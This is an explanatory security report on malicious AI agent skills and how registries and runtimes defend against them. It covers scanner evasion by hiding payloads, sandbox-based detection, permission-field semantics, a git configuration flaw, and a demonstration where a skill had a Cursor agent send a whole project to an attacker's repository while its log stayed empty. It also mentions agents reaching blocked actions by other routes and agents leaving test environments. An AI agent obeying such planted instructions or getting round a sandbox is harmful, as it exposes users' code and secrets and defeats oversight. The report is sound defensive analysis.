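The other method moves the harmful content to a place the scanner doesn't read and restores it when the agent runs the skill. More than 90% of skills disguised this way got past every scanner. Each scanner skipped some folders or file types.

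The researchers gave the attacker a considerable advantage by letting SkillCloak read each scanner's rules and rescan a skill after every change until no warnings remained. A real attacker could do the same with the open-source scanners in the test, which anyone can download, but would have more trouble with a registry that kept its rules private and limited repeated submissions.

Ji and colleagues also checked whether the disguise broke the skills. On 87 ordinary agent tasks, Codex and Claude Code did no measurably worse with disguised skills than with the originals. This is good evidence that a disguised skill can still do its advertised job, but the tasks used harmless skills, so the result doesn't show that every disguised attack would have succeeded.

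AIR's test skill, described earlier, passed security scanners without any disguise. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that these scanners included Cisco's and NVIDIA's.

### Running a skill to see what it does

Ji and colleagues then built SkillDetonate, which runs a skill in a sandbox with a real agent and evaluates it by its behaviour. If the skill tries to read a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, SkillDetonate returns a labelled placeholder instead of the secret. It tracks the label through files, programs and the text the agent receives. It flags the skill if labelled data goes to an unapproved host, or if the skill writes outside permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

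Some disguised skills write files with new instructions for the agent while they run. SkillDetonate detects these files and gives them to the same agent to follow. Without this feature, its detection rate on skills with hidden content fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

The main test used 150 synthetic malicious skills, each in its original form and two disguised forms. SkillDetonate caught 97% overall. It raised 3 false alarms in 150 runs on harmless skills (2%). With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%, and the runs appear to cover only 50 different skills.

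SkillDetonate caught 87% of real malicious skills. Ji and colleagues tested it on the 622 of the 703 MalSkillBench skills that could run fully in their Linux sandbox. They say the rest failed for engineering reasons, and they treat the 87% as a lower bound. After SkillCloak changed the appearance of the same skills, the detection rate of Cisco's static scanner in rule-based mode fell from 98.6% to 10.1%, while SkillDetonate's fell from 87.6% to 83.8%.

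Most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed never happened in the test, because the agent read the harmful instruction and didn't carry it out. A user's agent running on a different model might obey it. Other skills needed a server that had gone offline or an account the researchers hadn't set up. An attacker could also write a skill that does nothing harmful when it detects a test environment.

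Running each skill took about two and a half minutes, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. Testing all 67,453 skills in the ClawHub snapshot would take one machine about 119 days, or 100 machines a little over a day. A large registry could do that, though it would also have to test each new version.

### How many alarms are real

Most warnings from Wu and colleagues' detector would be false on a whole registry, and the same can be true of a more accurate detector. Suppose a registry has 10,000 packages, 1% of them malicious, and uses a detector that matches SkillDetonate's results on synthetic skills. The detector catches 97 of the 100 malicious packages but also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 198, so only about one in three of its 295 alarms is real.

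In general, if *p* is the share of packages that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged package is malicious is

*p* · *r* / (*p* · *r* + (1 − *p*) · *f*).

The table applies this to the highest and one of the lowest malware rates counted above, with *r* = 97% and *f* = 2% throughout.

| Share of packages that are malicious | Real alarms per 10,000 packages | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
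|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16%, as Liu and colleagues found | 16 | 200 | 7% |
| 1% | 97 | 198 | 33% |
| 11.9%, as Koi found | 1,154 | 176 | 87% |

During the ClawHavoc campaign, a registry could reasonably have blocked every flagged skill automatically. In quieter months, the same policy would mostly block skills from honest authors, so a person should review each flagged skill before the registry removes it. Reviewing the 295 alarms in the 1% case would take about 74 hours at 15 minutes each.

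How much a clean scan reduces risk depends on how much malware the scanner catches. If 1% of packages are malicious and a company installs 40 of them unscanned, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. With a scanner that catches 87% of malware, as SkillDetonate did with real samples, about one cleared package in 750 is malicious, and the company's risk from installing 40 cleared packages falls to about 5%. If attackers have learned to evade the scanner and it catches only 10%, as Cisco's rules did with disguised samples, about one cleared package in 110 is malicious and the risk barely falls, to about 31%.

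### The case for scanning anyway

People who build and use scanners mostly accept these limits, but their main reply is that many attackers don't disguise their code. Most of the real malware in MalSkillBench used the same trick, and several scanners now recognise it reliably. Ji and colleagues, whose experiment most undermined confidence in scanners, still recommend keeping static scanning as "hygiene". They also suggest rechecking each skill's hash before every run, which would catch a skill that rewrites its own files.

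Scanning also helps registries find and remove malware that is already public. Even a scanner with many false alarms can help choose what to examine more closely. Liu and colleagues used automatic pattern matching to narrow 98,380 skills down to 4,287, among which they found their 157 malicious ones. Running all 98,380 in containers would have taken about 23 times as much work. After they reported the 157 skills, the maintainers removed every one.

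Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, argue for several layers because different scanners detect different things. At least one of three scanners flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 ClawHub skills they studied, but only 468 were flagged by all three. A registry that blocked every skill flagged by any scanner would lose more than half its catalogue, while requiring all three to agree would miss most malware. ClawHub avoids both problems by having a language model weigh the scanners' results and make the decision. Of the model's 206 malicious verdicts, 50 were for skills that no scanner had flagged, based on evidence such as where the package came from.

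Part of the evidence for layering checks is weaker than Koc and colleagues suggest. They report that SkillSpector flagged only 6.8% of the malicious skills while VirusTotal flagged 72.8%, and conclude that the two tools cover different threats. But SkillSpector returned no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills and flagged all 14 of the others, so the figures are little evidence of which malware it would miss. A language model also assigned the malicious verdicts, and no human reviewer's labels were available to check them.

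Layers work best when each one does a different job. In the example with 295 alarms, suppose a second check catches 90% of the malware that reaches it and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless packages. If the two checks make independent mistakes, 87 real alarms and 10 false ones remain. The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 10 malicious packages that the first check caught. A registry might therefore use it to decide which skills to block immediately, and send the other flagged skills to a person.

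The defenders' argument depends on attackers staying careless, and some have already adapted. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found a malicious skill that got past both ClawHub's reviewer and VirusTotal because its author had made the file too large for them to scan properly. By October 2026, VirusTotal had analysed 35,878 skills and described such evasion in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). Programs like SkillCloak could make these disguises easy to produce, in which case registries will have to rely more on running skills and less on reading them.

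## Whether declared permissions are accurate and enforced

Signatures don't show that code is harmless, and scanners miss some malware, so many companies will rely on permissions to limit the damage a package can do. Invoice-export's declared permissions protect a company only if they are accurate and something stops the skill from exceeding them.

### What a permission field means

Skills have one standard field for permissions, the optional allowed-tools list. Li and colleagues point out that the specification defines what an author may put in the list but not what a runtime must do with it. They report that Claude Code applies the list, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, doesn't read it. They argue that this can leave users worse informed than if the field didn't exist, because someone may review a skill in a runtime that applies the list and then deploy it in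 one that doesn't.

The documentation confirms that runtimes differ and shows that a skill's tool list isn't a restriction even in Claude Code. The current Agent Skills specification defines the listed tools as "pre-approved". According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs them without asking while the skill is active, and "every tool remains callable". A skill that lists only the file-reading tool therefore skips the prompt for that tool but can still call the others. Users who want to block a tool have to write a deny rule in their own settings.

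Docker Agent, a runtime from the container company Docker, can enforce the same field. When it runs a skill as a separate sub-agent, the field's list restricts which of the main agent's tools the skill inherits. The table shows what happens if an author lists only a file-reading tool.

| Runtime | Effect of the list |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reading files needs no approval, and every other tool stays available under the user's own rules |
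| Anthropic's Agent SDK | None, because the application's settings decide |
| Docker Agent, with the skill as a sub-agent | The skill inherits only tools whose names match the list |

A runtime that ignores the list may therefore be stricter than Claude Code, because it doesn't let the skill's author waive any prompts. Confusingly, the Agent SDK has an application setting called allowed_tools, and Anthropic explains that tools missing from it also remain available.

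Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" in the month it came out. The specification's developers warn authors that the field is experimental, and Microsoft repeats the warning in its Agent Framework documentation. The warning helps authors, but a user who sees a short list of allowed tools can still easily mistake it for a limit.

Even a strictly enforced tool list would do little to restrict the invoice-export skill. The skill has to run a Python script, so the list would have to include a tool that runs commands, and the script could then do anything the sandbox permits.

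The other part of a skill's declaration is its description, written in ordinary prose. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration by the research group Cato CTRL, in which a skill presented as a GIF converter downloaded and ran ransomware. The user's approval covered file changes, downloads and network connections that nobody would expect from a GIF converter, and nothing checked whether the skill's behaviour matched its description. Isolating the skill's files and network access would have reduced what the ransomware could reach.

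Li and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether a sandbox is tight enough unless the skill has a binding declaration of what it needs. But making today's declarations binding would break many honest skills, given that 80.0% of the OpenClaw skills in Wu and colleagues' study had at least one mismatch. A company can correct declarations one skill at a time. For example, it can run invoice-export under its declared limits, check each blocked action, and update the declaration where the author forgot something.

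An unenforced declaration may still help when both sides want to cooperate. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose a permission file for websites and expect it to guide only agents willing to comply. A malicious skill won't comply willingly, so its declaration needs to be enforced.

### What the sandbox covers

A company could write accurate rules and still leave part of the runtime outside them. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, confines only shell commands. Joshi describes the same division in runtimes generally, where the operating system confines each command but the runtime's own file tools may run inside its main process. The table, based on Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, shows what limits each part of Claude Code.

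| What runs | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Shell commands and their child processes | Permission rules, and the sandbox if the user has turned it on |
| Built-in tools for reading and editing files | Permission rules |
| Local MCP servers | Permission rules decide whether the model may call a tool, but the server's process runs outside the sandbox |
| Hooks | No built-in sandbox |
| Control of the user's screen | A prompt for each application, on the user's real desktop |
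| Programs that the runtime starts for its own purposes | Precautions in the runtime's own code |

Where an administrator writes a rule can determine how much it covers. A sandbox rule that blocks a password file doesn't apply to Claude Code's built-in file tool. If the administrator writes a permission rule that denies reading the file, Claude Code also adds the path to the sandbox's rules, so the rule covers shell commands too. According to Anthropic, the permission rule also blocks the built-in tools for editing and writing the file. Joshi recommends hiding saved logins from every tool, but reports that his own runtime doesn't yet do this.

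A skill can also contain commands that Claude Code runs while loading it, such as one that lists recent code changes. Claude Code replaces each command with its output before the model receives the skill's text. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) warns that the model can't refuse a harmful command that has already run. Anthropic provides a setting that turns these commands off for skills from users, projects and plugins, and administrators can enforce it across a company. Docker Agent never runs them in skills it fetches from GitHub.

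If a required program is missing or the computer doesn't support the sandbox, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs commands without it. If the sandbox blocks a command, the model may try to run it again outside the sandbox, which needs approval under the ordinary rules. Companies can turn off both behaviours, so that Claude Code won't start without a sandbox and can't retry a blocked command outside it.

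The container program Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and several cloud tools may fail in it on macOS, so Anthropic tells users to list these as commands that run outside the sandbox. A company can set such a list centrally, but developers can add to it, and Anthropic offers no setting to prevent this. A company that needs to confine every command would have to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine that its developers can't reconfigure.

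### A flaw in viewing file changes

GitLab (2026) reported a serious example of a helper program outside the usual controls. When a developer viewed the changes in a file, DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop program for managing code written with AI assistants, called git to compare two versions. Git can run other programs named in a project's configuration, so an attacker who controlled that configuration could make the comparison run a harmful command.

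The developers of DeepSeek-Reasonix knew about this kind of risk, and their program switched off several dangerous git settings each time it called git. But it left on one that projects can set separately for each type of file. A comment in the code described this gap, but nobody had closed it.

This was the kind of blocklist failure that leads administrators to prefer allowlists for programs. The developers had to find every dangerous setting, because an attacker could use any they missed. A sandbox around the model's shell commands wouldn't have helped, because the program itself called git when the developer opened the view.

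A normal git download doesn't copy the configuration file involved, which made the attack harder. The danger came mainly from projects obtained in other ways, or from an agent already on the machine that changed the file. Codex's protection of the .git folder, described earlier, prevents sandboxed commands from making that change.

GitLab reported the flaw on 27 August 2026, and the maintainers released a fix on 30 September in Studio 2.21.0 and version 1.39.3 of the npm package. GitLab advises developers of similar tools to override every setting that can start a program, on every call. A safer option is to have git return only the stored file contents and compare them inside the tool, which avoids the git features that start other programs.

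GitLab says several widely used coding agents have the same kind of flaw. It hasn't named them because their developers are still working on fixes, so outsiders can't check the claim yet. It is plausible, since many agent runtimes call git and each has to make its own list of settings to override.

### Theft by permitted actions

Complete coverage doesn't prevent a package from misusing access it legitimately has. In February 2026, Mitiga Labs' *007* demonstrated this with a skill for writing software tests in the code editor Cursor. The skill produced good tests, but it also had the agent send the whole project to a public repository the researchers controlled. The agent then summarised its work on the tests, and the log file the researchers checked was empty.

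The agent read the project, ran git and contacted GitHub, as a programmer's agent may do many times a day. The attack succeeded because no rule limited where the agent could send the project.

The demonstration shows that the theft is possible, but not how often it would work. Cursor didn't fully follow the instructions on the first run, and the researchers revised the skill before the theft succeeded. The theft also required four interactions from the user, so a later press release on Business Wire overstated the result when it described the theft as happening "without user prompts".

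Permission systems usually list files and hosts separately, so a program can attempt to send any file it can read to any host it can contact. With 2,000 project files and 30 permitted hosts, there are 60,000 possible transfers, and a skill that writes tests may need none of them. The invoice-export skill is permitted to send files only to the accounting service.

Denying network access is the simplest rule that would have stopped Mitiga's skill. An agent can usually write and run tests using only the project's files and the libraries already installed. If the tests need new libraries, the company can let the agent download them from an internal copy of the public registry that doesn't accept uploads.

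A rule that permits github.com is too broad, because the stolen project went to the same host as legitimate work. If the agent has to publish code, the company should limit it to the company's own repositories. The proxy would have to decrypt the request to identify the repository, since the host name is the same for every GitHub account. A company that keeps its code on its own server could allow only that server's host name, without decrypting anything.

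Mitiga mainly advised reviewing skills before installation, including looking for instructions that suppress messages or approve commands in advance. Such a review would probably catch this skill, but the reviewer has to recognise the harmful instruction among hundreds of ordinary lines. A later Mitiga Labs report also covered restricting agents' outbound access, which works even if the reviewer misses something.

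### What tight rules do to agents' work

Narrow rules protect more, but they may also stop an agent from finishing its work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 12 pairings of a language model and an agent runtime. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 computing tasks in which agents normally have administrator access to a test machine. Each pairing attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 9,612 attempts.

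At the open level, the agent had administrator rights, unrestricted network access and a writable disk. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level also made the system folders read-only, blocked other ways of gaining extra privileges and sent all network traffic through a proxy with a fixed allowlist. The allowlist contained 205 domains that developers commonly need, plus the runtime maker's own service, and the researchers didn't add domains to suit the tasks.

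Linux enforced these rules on the agent and every program it started. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, so an agent learned of them only when an operation failed. Even at the strictest level, the agents could read most files, because the file rules were meant to prevent tampering. The test therefore doesn't show the drawbacks of also hiding files from an agent.

Before each run, an automatic check attempted forbidden operations in the new sandbox, both directly and through several workarounds, and confirmed that permitted operations still worked. If any required check failed, the researchers discarded the sandbox and started again with a new one. Claude Code instead continues without a sandbox by default if the sandbox can't start. Companies could run similar checks on their own machines, because a settings file shows only what an administrator intended.

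Every pairing of model and runtime solved fewer tasks at the strictest level. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 in xAI's own runtime had the smallest drop in success rate and the largest increase in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code had the largest drop in success rate, and its cost rose by 21.4%.

The strictest rules made seven of the 89 tasks impossible. The table gives the average results for the other 82, which each still had at least one working solution.

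| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strictest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost, and the network, file and other restrictions together added only 1.8. This is encouraging for companies whose agents already run without administrator rights, because they have already taken most of the loss. The result may not apply to every kind of work, since many Terminal-Bench tasks involve installing software or changing the system.

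The financial cost depended heavily on the pairing of model and runtime. With GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, the cost of one pass through all 89 tasks rose from $13.28 to $15.41 and the success rate fell from 71.9% to 53.9%, so the cost per solved task rose from about 21 cents to about 32 cents. With Grok 4.5 in xAI's runtime, the success rate fell less, from 82.0% to 74.9%, but the cost per solved task rose from 63 cents to $1.85.

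To find out why costs rose, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest rules and examined what it did. They attributed the extra cost almost entirely to workarounds. When a rule blocked the usual method, the agent built tools from source code or looked for substitute data. These were legitimate attempts to finish the task, but an agent that keeps trying other methods may find one the administrator forgot to block, even if nobody has attacked the agent.

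Most of the drop in success came from 32 tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked. Success on these fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks where that solution still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference that may be due to chance. A company can therefore predict much of the drop by testing known solutions under the proposed rules before giving the work to an agent. If invoice-export works under its narrow limits, those limits probably have almost no effect on the agent's success rate.

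The losses across all 89 tasks are slightly too high because some of the benchmark's automatic graders were too strict. One accepted a software tool only if the agent had installed it in a particular system folder, which the rules made read-only. The researchers changed that grader to accept the tool in the agent's own workspace, and the success rate on that task rose from 0% to 80.6%. They corrected five graders in all, which changed the results of only two tasks.

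The study covers one benchmark, and three attempts per task are too few to rank the pairings reliably. It also did not measure security benefits, so a company still has to estimate how much the rules reduce its risk before deciding whether they are worth adopting.

### Approval prompts and broad rules

Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on agents, and tight rules would add 30%, or $30,000. If the theft of its code would cost $2 million, the rules pay for themselves when they reduce the yearly chance of theft by more than 1.5 percentage points. The company should also count the value of tasks that agents no longer finish. For a public project with no secrets on the machine, broad access may be the better choice. A bank has more to lose and could justify spending much more on tight rules.

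As a compromise, many runtimes can have the agent ask a person before it does something the rules don't cover. This works well if requests are rare. A developer who gets 150 requests a day and takes ten seconds on each spends 25 minutes a day on them, and approval fatigue becomes likely because most of the requests are for harmless operations.

The user would have found it hard to catch Mitiga's skill, despite having four chances to intervene, because git commands are ordinary when an agent works on code. The user would have been more likely to notice if a request had clearly named an unfamiliar repository as the destination.

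Prompts can also broaden the rules over time. When a sandboxed command in Claude Code needs a new host, the runtime asks the user, and approval adds the host to the allowed list. A developer who approves two hosts a week adds about 100 in a year. Each addition was reasonable for some task, but any later command can use the whole list. Companies can prevent this by blocking unlisted hosts without asking, though someone then has to handle requests for new ones. They could also remove hosts that nobody has used for a few months.

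Software can also answer the requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now starts in "auto mode" on its Pro, Max and Team plans, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions. This saves time and avoids reviewer fatigue, but the classifier can misjudge an action. Anthropic says users can combine it with the sandbox. That seems wise, because the operating system will block access to a forbidden file or host even if the classifier has approved the command.

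The best way to reduce fatigue is to remove the need for most permission prompts. A runtime can let the invoice-export skill read its own folder and contact the accounting service without a prompt, and block everything else. It would then prompt a person only when the skill's declared access changes. Programming work is less predictable, so developers will still need some prompts or somewhat broader rules.

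### The case for stronger isolation

In 2026, AI agents left test environments meant to contain them, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Advocates of sandboxing can argue that such failures call for stronger isolation, fewer secrets inside the sandbox and less outbound access. Anthropic warns that its shell sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary" and describes containers and virtual machines as alternatives.

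Stronger isolation deals well with gaps in coverage. If the whole runtime is inside a virtual machine, the same outer boundary applies to shell commands, file tools, hooks, local MCP servers and git, whatever a package declares. But the company has to avoid giving the machine a way around that boundary. For example, Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control channel effectively gives a sandboxed program access to the host.

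Keeping secrets out of the sandbox limits the harm if the boundary fails. Claude Code's sandbox leaves credential files readable by default, and sandboxed commands also inherit any passwords in the runtime's environment variables. Anthropic recommends that companies block access to the credential folders, and provides a setting that removes Anthropic and cloud credentials from the environment. A project can also block access to the user's whole home folder except for the project itself.

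Neither measure would have protected the project in Mitiga's demonstration. The agent needed the code to write tests, so the code would have been inside even the strongest virtual machine. Only a limit on outbound access could have kept it there. A company can let the agent finish its changes without a connection to GitHub, then have a separate program outside the virtual machine send them to one fixed repository. The agent could not choose the destination, and a developer could review the changes before that program sent them.
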